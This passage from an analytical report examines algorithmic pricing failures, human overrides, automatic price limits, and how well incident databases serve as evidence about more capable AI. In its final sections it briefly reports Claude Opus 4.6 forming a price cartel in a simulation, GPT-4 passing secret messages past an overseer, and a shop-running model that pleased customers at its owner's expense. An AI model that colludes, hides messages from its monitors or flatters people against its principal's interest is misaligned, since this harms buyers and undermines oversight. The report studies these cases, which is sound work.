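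The exchanges later cancelled many of the extreme trades, and regulators changed the rules. By November 2010, a trial scheme paused trading in most large companies' shares if the price moved more than 10% in five minutes. From 6 December, market makers in those shares had to keep new quotes within 8% of the best available price during most of the day and within 20% near the opening and close. The limit was 30% for shares outside the scheme.

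A bad price in one contract can also spread to others. CME Group's technical document *Velocity Logic* describes another pause of a few seconds, which can halt a whole group of related futures when the leading contract triggers it. A repricing company could similarly stop all its updates if hundreds of unrelated products suddenly became much cheaper.

### How often managers override prices, and whether it helps

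Shops and hotels rely more on people to catch bad prices. At the fashion chain Zara, managers have the final say on clearance prices, and *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines how they used it. Each week, software recommended the prices that would maximise revenue from the remaining stock. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, using the software had raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Managers' bonuses also rose with revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations voluntarily.

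Zara's managers often did not follow the pricing software's recommendations. In the winter 2010 sales, managers responsible for countries where Zara owned the shops followed 61.0% of the recommendations, set a lower price 22.6% of the time and set a higher one 16.4% of the time. Franchise managers, who worked for other companies and did not have to use the software, followed only 46.4% and set a lower price 38.5% of the time. When managers disagreed with the software, they typically cut a price it had recommended leaving unchanged.

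The managers still used an older rule of thumb of cutting a price if the stock would not sell out before the sales ended. Suppose 100 coats remain. At €40 the shop would sell 70 and take in €2,800, while at €25 it would sell all 100 and take in €2,500. A manager who wants to sell out chooses €25, and the shop takes in €300 less. The mistake is hard to undo, because Zara does not let prices rise again during the sales.

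The managers used clearing stock as a proxy for revenue, so overriding the software replaced a suitable objective with a worse one. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that each extra week of unsold stock made managers more likely to depart from the software's recommendation, and by a larger amount. Each extra price category in a product group, which added to the number of decisions, made managers of Zara's own shops 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the software, but franchise managers 1.5 points less likely.

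Zara then began showing the managers a measure of their revenue, which had no clear effect. A year later, it added their own figure from the same week of the previous year, and the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own shops. The revenue figure had apparently meant little to them without a comparison.

Revenue also improved between 2010 and 2013, but this is weak evidence that overrides had been costing money. All managers received the changes at the same times, and much else could have changed in three years. The 5.8% gain from the pilot is also inconclusive, because it compares the software with the old way of setting prices and so cannot show which individual overrides were mistakes.

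In *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023) studied nine hotels, most of them in resorts, over about 14 months. The pricing software changed its recommendation for a given room and date about once every seven days, but managers changed the actual price only about once every 35. The hotels were family-run, with around 50 rooms, and their managers spent a small part of the week on pricing.

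When managers did change a price, they set it to exactly what the software recommended 84% of the time in the main sample, and 95% of the time if the recommendation had moved by more than 10%. Accepting the recommended price took one click, while choosing a different one meant opening another screen and typing it in.

Garcia and colleagues think the software's designers responded to this inertia by making it exaggerate the price changes it recommended. If its data showed that a room's best price had risen by €10, the software would recommend a rise of about €12, because a larger change was more likely to get the manager's attention. The researchers had no access to the software's code, so they estimated this figure by fitting a model to the managers' behaviour. If they are right, a slow human check can make the recommendations less accurate.

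The researchers also used the model to estimate what would happen if the software set every price itself. Compared with never changing prices, the existing arrangement reduced the expected loss from mispricing by at most about 2%. Full automation would reduce it by 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel, and about 80% of that benefit would come from changing prices more often. The managers could have gathered more information about the right price than the software had, but they seldom took the time.

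This is good evidence that waiting for a person has a cost even when nothing has gone wrong, but weaker evidence for removing the person. The model covers ordinary changes in demand and assumes that the software aims at the hotel's profit, so it leaves out faults such as one that puts every room on sale for a penny. A hotel would have to weigh a steady gain from automation against a rare, large loss, and nine hotels over 14 months are too few to show how rare that loss is.

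Other studies suggest that people help most when they know something the data do not contain. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) cites a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha in which merchants could change a central planning system's recommendations. Their changes reduced profit overall but raised it for growing products with little sales history. The paper also cites a study in which staff at a child welfare hotline were more likely to override a risk score when a technical fault had made it wrong. People can therefore sometimes recognise a bad output, even if they also reject many good ones.

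### When a human limit improves the price

A manager can set a limit in advance instead of reviewing each price. Chen and colleagues analyse the simplest version, in which the shop charges the software's price or the manager's cap, whichever is lower. The cap changes the result only when the software's price is above it, so its value is the average improvement in those cases. This average can be negative.

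The coffee seller with a unit cost of 20 and a best price of 45 shows the trade-off. If the software wrongly computes a price of 60, the seller earns 800. A cap of 50 would raise that to 1,200 and would not reduce profit when the software correctly computes 45. A cap of 30 would leave profit at 800 when the software makes that error, and would reduce it from 1,250 to 800 when the price is correct. The ideal fixed cap is the best price itself, but managers need the software because they don't know that price.

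Chen and colleagues show that such limits usually stop helping if the software becomes steadily more accurate with more data and the manager does not. They find that the limits continue to help when the software ignores competitors, assumes the wrong kind of demand curve, or has been given bad data. More data of the same kind would not fix these faults.

One suggested fix for software that ignores competitors is to match the rival's price whenever it is lower. In the coffee market without costs, a demand model that left out the rival could lead a seller to charge 40. If the rival charges 30, the seller earns 2,000 by staying at 40 and 2,100 by matching. If the rival charges 20, the seller earns the same either way. If the rival charges 15, the seller earns 1,400 by staying at 40 and only 1,275 by matching. The rule therefore helps unless the rival's price is far below the competitive level.

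That calculation treats the rival's price as fixed. Over a longer period, a rival that expects the seller to match every price cut has less reason to make one. Quick-reacting rules kept prices high this way in Brown and MacKay's model, so a limit that corrects a forecast in the short term could weaken competition over time.

The suggested check for a wrong demand curve is to find the past price that earned the most profit and keep the software within a range around it. This could also help with a wrong objective, which Chen and colleagues do not study. In the example where a price of 45 earns the most profit, software that maximises revenue would charge 35. A manager who looked at past profits would raise that price, but one who looked at past sales might lower it further. Zara's managers had bonuses tied to revenue and still watched the stock, so a limit set by a person does not always reflect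 what the owner wants.

### Automatic stops, approvals and delays

An automatic stop can halt sales before anyone notices a bad price. Suppose a shop takes an item off sale for two hours whenever its price changes by more than 20% in an hour. If the shop normally sells ten units an hour at a profit of £4 each, every stop costs it £80 in lost profit. The steady error of £5 on a £20 item would trigger the stop at once, saving nearly all of the £1,200. The rule would pay for itself even if only one stop in 14 caught a real error.

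The same stop would miss the price that falls by 5% an hour, although that error costs more. Comparing each price with last week's would catch it at the fifth update, after a loss of about £95 instead of £2,110. A price that rises by 1% a day would pass both checks and be 35% higher after a month. To catch that, the shop needs a fixed reference, such as price limits that a person sets and reviews periodically.

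A system that stops sales at a bad price also needs a way to set a new one. The futures exchange used its five-second pause to collect new orders and find a new price by auction. A shop has no such auction, so it must return to the last good price or keep the item off sale until an employee responds. If the stop happens during the staff Christmas party, it limits the loss, but the item may earn nothing until morning.

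With an approval threshold, small price changes take effect automatically and large ones wait for a person to approve them. Garcia and colleagues mention that some pricing companies offer this, and RealPage's auto-accept limits worked similarly. A threshold should catch a misplaced decimal point or a sudden jump in the forecast, but it also delays the largest correct changes, which are often the most valuable. When the hotel managers did change a price after a large move in the recommendation, they copied the recommendation 95% of the time, which could mean that it was good or that they hardly checked it.

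Reviewing held prices can also take too much staff time. At Royal Caribbean's 15 million prices a day, a threshold that held back one price in a thousand would produce 15,000 approval requests. At 30 seconds each, these would take 125 hours of staff time every day, and someone who approves prices that quickly will probably miss some bad ones.

A company can also delay changes, for example by holding new prices for an hour or trying them on a few products first. If RepricerExpress had sent new prices for 1% of its clients' listings and waited, the first shoppers to notice would have found far fewer bargains. Waiting also slows feedback between sellers. If the sellers of the fly book had updated their prices every ten minutes instead of once a day, its price would have peaked in eight and a half hours.

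How much a delay matters depends on how quickly demand changes. An hour's delay matters much more for a taxi fare after a concert than for a textbook. The hotel estimates suggest that even a few weeks' delay can eliminate most of what good software would earn. A delay helps catch bad prices only if a person or a separate program checks the new prices during it, so it works best together with a stop.

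These controls are unlikely to catch a price that is profitable and only slightly too high. The rents in the RealPage case mostly moved in small steps, and property managers could review them every morning. A tighter threshold would have sent more recommendations to the same managers, whose companies gained from higher rents. Catching such a price requires someone who does not profit from it and can estimate what it would otherwise have been. Tenants had a motive to challenge the rents but lacked the data to make that estimate, and the Justice Department sued only in 2024, with the help of RealPage's internal messages.

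## How strong the incidents are as evidence

The textbook priced at $23.7 million is enough to prove that a pricing system can meet its objective and still produce a result its owner would reject. Such incidents are more often used to support a larger claim, that automated optimisers tend to fail this way and that more capable AI systems will too. That argument has four premises:

1. The incidents happened as reported.
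2. A misspecified objective caused them, and no bug, bad forecast or human intention explains them better.
3. They are typical enough to say something about deployed optimisers.
4. The same causes operate in more capable AI systems.

The conclusion can be doubtful even if each premise is fairly likely. If each of the four premises has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41%.

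### Did the incidents happen as reported?

The most reliable accounts come from official findings and from admissions people made against their own interest. The poster seller David Topkins agreed to plead guilty to price fixing, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reached its conclusions on insurance renewals after studying the whole market. No court has made a comparable finding about RealPage's rent software or Amazon's Project Nessie.

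A settlement is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a formal finding. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors of this public collection of reported AI failures to keep describing wrongdoing as alleged when a company settles without admitting it. The size of the payment alone doesn't show how likely the company was to lose at trial. A company with a 20% chance of losing $1 billion and a company with a 50% chance of losing $400 million both have an expected loss of $200 million, so either might settle for that sum.

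Company statements are most believable when they embarrass the company, as Informed Repricer's account of its own bug did. Other statements suit the audience they were written for. ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found marketing material in which RealPage said that Greystar's buildings using its software "outperformed their markets by 4.8%" in one downturn. In a reply summarised by the AI Incident Database, RealPage stressed that the software can lower rents when demand falls. Neither statement is an independent measurement, though both could be true, because a building that cuts its rents quickly may fill more flats than its rivals.

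Figures from competing vendors, such as Feedvisor's figure of up to 75 million items priced at a penny in the RepricerExpress failure, deserve the least trust. The retailer Go2Games reported its own loss to the penny, which is better evidence, although it also had an interest in the figure because it hoped for compensation.

Most of these doubts concern the size or cause of an incident. Few people dispute that the book reached its absurd price, that goods sold for a penny, or that Uber's fares quadrupled in Sydney.

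### What caused them?

The table applies the three-question test to the main cases. High confidence means the evidence rules out the other answers, medium means it favours one answer, and low means one new document could change the answer.

| Case | Answer | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Making of a Fly* | Misspecified objective | High | Prices matched two simple rules, and one seller reset its price |
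| Uber in Sydney | Misspecified objective | Medium | Uber reversed the fares, and had already agreed to emergency caps in the US |
| Flash Crash, the fund's selling program | Misspecified objective | Medium | Regulators reconstructed the rule, but the fund's objection to the result is an inference |
| Instacart's price tests | Misspecified objective | Medium | Instacart ended the tests, perhaps to avoid trouble with regulators |
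| Airbnb's Smart Pricing | Served Airbnb, but misspecified for hosts with high costs | Low | Simulations, and a field study that did not measure profit |
| Zillow Offers | Model error and a misspecified purchase target | Low | Company statements and press reports, without data on individual homes |
| RepricerExpress | Bug | Low | The software reportedly ignored minimum prices, but the company confirmed no cause |
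| Informed Repricer, 2018 | Bug | High | The company's detailed post-mortem |
| Wrong delivery charges in Amazon's data | Data error | Medium | One vendor's report and matching complaints from sellers |
| MediaWorld's €15 iPads | Data error | Low | A company statement made during a legal dispute |
| Insurance renewals | Served insurers at customers' expense | High | The FCA's findings |
| Poster sellers | Served sellers at buyers' expense | High | A guilty plea and a British fine |
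| RealPage | Served RealPage, and perhaps landlords as a group | Medium | Internal messages quoted in a complaint that no court has tested |
| German petrol stations | Served the stations, if software raised the margins | Low | A statistical study that had to infer which stations used software |
| Project Nessie | Served Amazon, or tried to repair a misspecified rule | Low | An allegation and a denial |
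| Anthropic's shop | Poor judgement and a trained tendency to please, closest to model error | Medium | Anthropic's account, and the effect of later changes |
| Oasis tickets | No real-time pricing algorithm found | High | The Competition and Markets Authority's investigation |

A misspecified objective is the main explanation in only four of the 17 cases, and only for the fly book is confidence in that explanation high. Another four cases are bugs or data errors, and in four more the software mainly served its owner. These counts don't show how common each kind of failure is, because the list consists of cases that became famous or that someone had the data to study.

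The fly book is the clearest case partly because its software was so simple that Michael Eisen could work out both sellers' pricing rules from the prices on a web page. Nobody could do that with Zillow's valuation model or a language model, so the evidence about what caused a failure is weakest for the systems that most resemble advanced AI.

Incident databases do little to fill this gap. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 records from the AI Incident Database. Richards and colleagues accept the criticism that news reports rarely contain enough technical detail to explain a failure. The database began recording official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, but only 5.8% of new incidents had one.

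The AI Incident Database's categories also combine different faults. Its entries on the fly book (*Incident 528*) and Zillow (*Incident 149*) both carry the machine-assigned label "lack of capability or robustness". More capable forecasting might have helped Zillow, but not the two booksellers, whose pricing rules used no forecast. A researcher who counted these labels could not tell how often a wrong objective was to blame.

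### Are the incidents typical?

Absurd prices are much more likely to reach the news than slightly wrong ones. Suppose that, among a million prices for £20 items, 100 are a penny and 10,000 are 3% too high. If journalists reported half of the penny prices and one in 10,000 of the slightly high ones, they would report 50 penny prices and one overcharge, although 99% of the errors were overcharges. If each item sold once, the overcharges would cost buyers £6,000 and the penny prices would cost sellers £1,999.

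The other 989,900 prices in this example are correct, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for real shops. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains why a count of incidents is hard to interpret without that figure. If reports of pricing failures double, the software may have become worse, more shops may be using it, or journalists may have become more interested in them.

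Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting with a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. For pricing, one might ask how many offers managed by repricers on a marketplace sold below cost in a year because of a software fault. Answering that requires both the number of such sales and the number of offers. They advise giving no estimate when experts cannot narrow it to within a factor of 100, and giving none is probably right for pricing today.

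Trends are easier to estimate than totals if the bias in reporting stays the same, but it may not. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public interest in AI leads to more reports in the AI Incident Database, while failures attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine. The paper's best guess is that under-reporting is the larger problem.

Incident databases are especially likely to miss gradual harm. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that the two databases it used define an incident as a single event, so harm that builds up over time seldom appears. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers incidents involving children, reports a similar bias toward sudden events that alarm people or lead to legal action. An extra $25 a month on a tenant's rent is neither sudden nor visible, and the RealPage case was recorded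 as an incident only after journalists and renters' lawyers took it up. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), databases that rely on the press also overrepresent large English-speaking companies.

The incidents are also biased toward faults that did damage. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a failure stopped by a built-in safeguard usually doesn't count even as a near miss. If a price floor halts two repricers that are undercutting each other, the database has no record of it, even though the repricers' rules were as badly chosen as the booksellers'. Misspecified objectives could therefore be much more common than they appear from the incidents, and much less harmful on average.

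Studies of whole markets, such as the FCA's insurance study and the research on German petrol stations, avoid some of these problems because they include sellers whose prices never made the news. Both point towards modest overcharging that suits the seller, so this may be a more typical problem than the absurd prices that owners reject.

### How incident databases handle pricing

Editors of the AI Incident Database check whether a proposed case involves a specific event, an identifiable AI system, and harm greater than an ordinary inconvenience. They also ask whether the evidence is adequate and whether the system helped cause the harm, meaning that the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. A study that finds a pattern but no particular event normally becomes an "issue", a separate category for hazards and concerns.

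These rules favour lawsuits, because a legal complaint names the parties and describes a loss. The AI Incident Database's *Algorithmic pricing systems* lists three incidents, all based on lawsuits:

- Petrol stations in California allegedly used Kalibrate's software to coordinate prices, adding up to 30 cents a gallon where many stations had adopted it.
- McDonald's allegedly used an AI pricing engine to coordinate menu prices. The company says its franchisees set their own prices.
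- Casino hotels in Atlantic City allegedly shared data through a pricing platform and accepted about 90% of its recommendations.

The German petrol study would probably count only as an issue under the current rules, although it analysed actual prices and no court has tested the Californian complaint.

That list of three also leaves out the fly book, Zillow and RealPage, which have records elsewhere in the AI Incident Database. It omits *Incident 206*, on higher Tinder prices for older users, and *Incident 407*, on Uber's surge pricing and shorter waits in mostly white neighbourhoods. RealPage's alleged conduct in Canada has a separate record, *Incident 894*. The number of pricing incidents therefore depends on how editors label and divide them.

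Individual records can be wrong too. The fly book's entry gives the date as April 2023, although both of its sources are from 2011, and lists Amazon as the developer, the deployer and the victim. It is also debatable whether two rules that each multiply a rival's price are AI. According to the AI Incident Database, no clear line separates algorithms from intelligence.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies on software instead of editors. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor considers only news events already tagged with AI concepts, so a report of a "pricing glitch" that never mentioned AI would probably not qualify. Language models then classify each event as an incident, where harm occurred, or a hazard, where harm plausibly could occur. They also label the individual articles, and the event receives the most common label.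 The OECD does not verify the facts. Its description of the method gives the average daily number of incidents and hazards as about 10 in one place and 30 in another.

The OECD's *Walmart's AI-Driven Surveillance Pricing Sparks Public Backlash and State Bans* shows that an event's label can depend on how models classify two articles. The models classified four of the seven articles as hazards, two as incidents and one as background information, so the event was labelled a hazard. If they had classified two of the four hazard articles as incidents, the event would have been labelled an incident.

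The monitor can also present an allegation as fact. The machine-written explanation in the OECD's *AI-Driven Rent Price Fixing Sparks DOJ Lawsuit Against Major Landlords* (2025) describes RealPage's software as part of an actual, rather than alleged, anti-competitive scheme. The OECD's *AI-Driven Dynamic Pricing Leads to Consumer Harm and Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026) says that Instacart's pricing used personal data. Instacart denies this, and the study that exposed its price tests did not find it. Both databases are useful for finding cases, but neither is a sound basis for estimating how often pricing software fails.

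### Do the same causes operate in more capable AI?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that these incidents are evidence about more advanced AI. It covers risks that arise when AI systems interact. One is collusion, where systems cooperate although people want them to compete, as in its real-world example of the German petrol market. Another is a feedback loop, such as the Flash Crash. A footnote mentions the Amazon pricing of *The Making of a Fly* as an "amusing and fortunately harmless" case. Hammond and colleagues expect collusion to become a greater risk as companies adopt more advanced systems for pricing and trading.

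Hammond and colleagues mainly argue that such failures can occur even if every system does what its owner wants, because the owners' interests differ. The two coffee sellers from the earlier example could both have software that does exactly what they want and still charge 50, at the buyers' expense. This supports a claim about how systems interact more than one about misspecified objectives. Hammond and colleagues deliberately leave out the problem of aligning a single AI system with its owner's goals.

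They also draw a stronger conclusion from the petrol study than it supports. They say its results "strongly suggest" that the algorithms adapted their strategies to collude, but the study reports no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour. They do concede to sceptics that collusion in markets is an old problem and that most pricing algorithms are unsophisticated by the standards of modern AI.

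Experiments with language models help close that gap. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.6's price cartel in Vending-Bench, a simulated business, as a sign that collusion can arise from optimisation without anyone asking for it. The model later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". It was far more capable than a repricer, though its market was only a simulation.

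Sceptics can explain the same incidents without any theory of AI. *Models Behaving Badly*, a blog post by the analytics company FICO, blames the fly book's price on a shortage of good analysts. FICO has an interest in that diagnosis, but a competent analyst would probably have added a price ceiling. Others see RealPage as an ordinary competition case. Fortune quotes Merrick Garland, then US attorney general, as saying that the company had "found a new way to scheme with landlords". A New York Times article listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 376* compares such software to the executives who flew to resorts in the 1990s to fix the price of an animal feed additive.

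These explanations fit many of the cases, but the same ordinary causes can operate in advanced AI. People who write instructions for an AI agent also forget to state what they take for granted. They may test the agent alone and then release it among other agents that react to it. It may act faster than they can check, and they have little reason to investigate an error that makes them money. Hammond and colleagues add that many seemingly separate agents may rely on the same few models and so make the same mistake at once. Competing landlords who used the same rent software are a small precedent for this shared reliance.

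Pricing failures are easier to repair than the failures of more general AI agents. A price is a single number, so a ceiling is enough to stop a spiral like the fly book's. An agent that writes code, sends emails and spends money can cause harm in too many ways for one upper and lower limit to cover. A repricer also cannot hide what it is doing, so pricing incidents offer almost no evidence about AI systems that deceive their overseers. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, passed secret messages to another model undetected 26% of the time, despite an equally capable overseer.

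Greater capability could also prevent some failures. A language model would very probably notice that $2 million is too much for a used biology textbook. But a model can notice a problem and still fail to correct it, as happened with the staff discounts in Anthropic's shop.

Pricing cases are therefore reasonable evidence that incomplete instructions and unexpected interactions will cause trouble in more capable systems. They are much weaker evidence of how severe the trouble will be, because most of the failures were easy to reverse once someone noticed them.

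### Data that would strengthen the case

Companies could keep a dated log of each system's objective, including any defaults the vendor chose, and examples of results the owner would reject. Investigators could then answer the third question of the test without relying on what the owner said after a scandal. Hammond and colleagues recommend "reward reports" for systems that keep learning after release, because a description written before release can go out of date.

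Override records would show which recommendations people rejected and why. RealPage required landlords to give written reasons, so it may already hold thousands of useful judgements. Records of acceptance are harder to interpret. The hotel managers, for example, may hardly have checked the prices they accepted.

Random audits would provide the missing estimate of how many prices are correct. If auditors checked 10,000 prices chosen at random and found no absurd ones, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate of absurd prices was below three in 10,000. A company that sets 15 million prices a day could still be setting up to 4,500 absurd ones, so an audit would have to be very large to detect rare failures.

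Randomised roll-outs could show whether software raises prices, but researchers would have to assign the software at random to whole towns, not to individual sellers. In the earlier coffee example, both sellers charge 33.3 without software. When seller A adopts a fast pricing rule, A charges 33.9 and B charges 35.7. A researcher who compared the two sellers would conclude that the software had lowered A's price by 1.8, when it had raised both prices. Comparing towns that got the software with towns that did not would avoid this mistake, but it would require many towns and a vendor willing to turn away customers in half of them.
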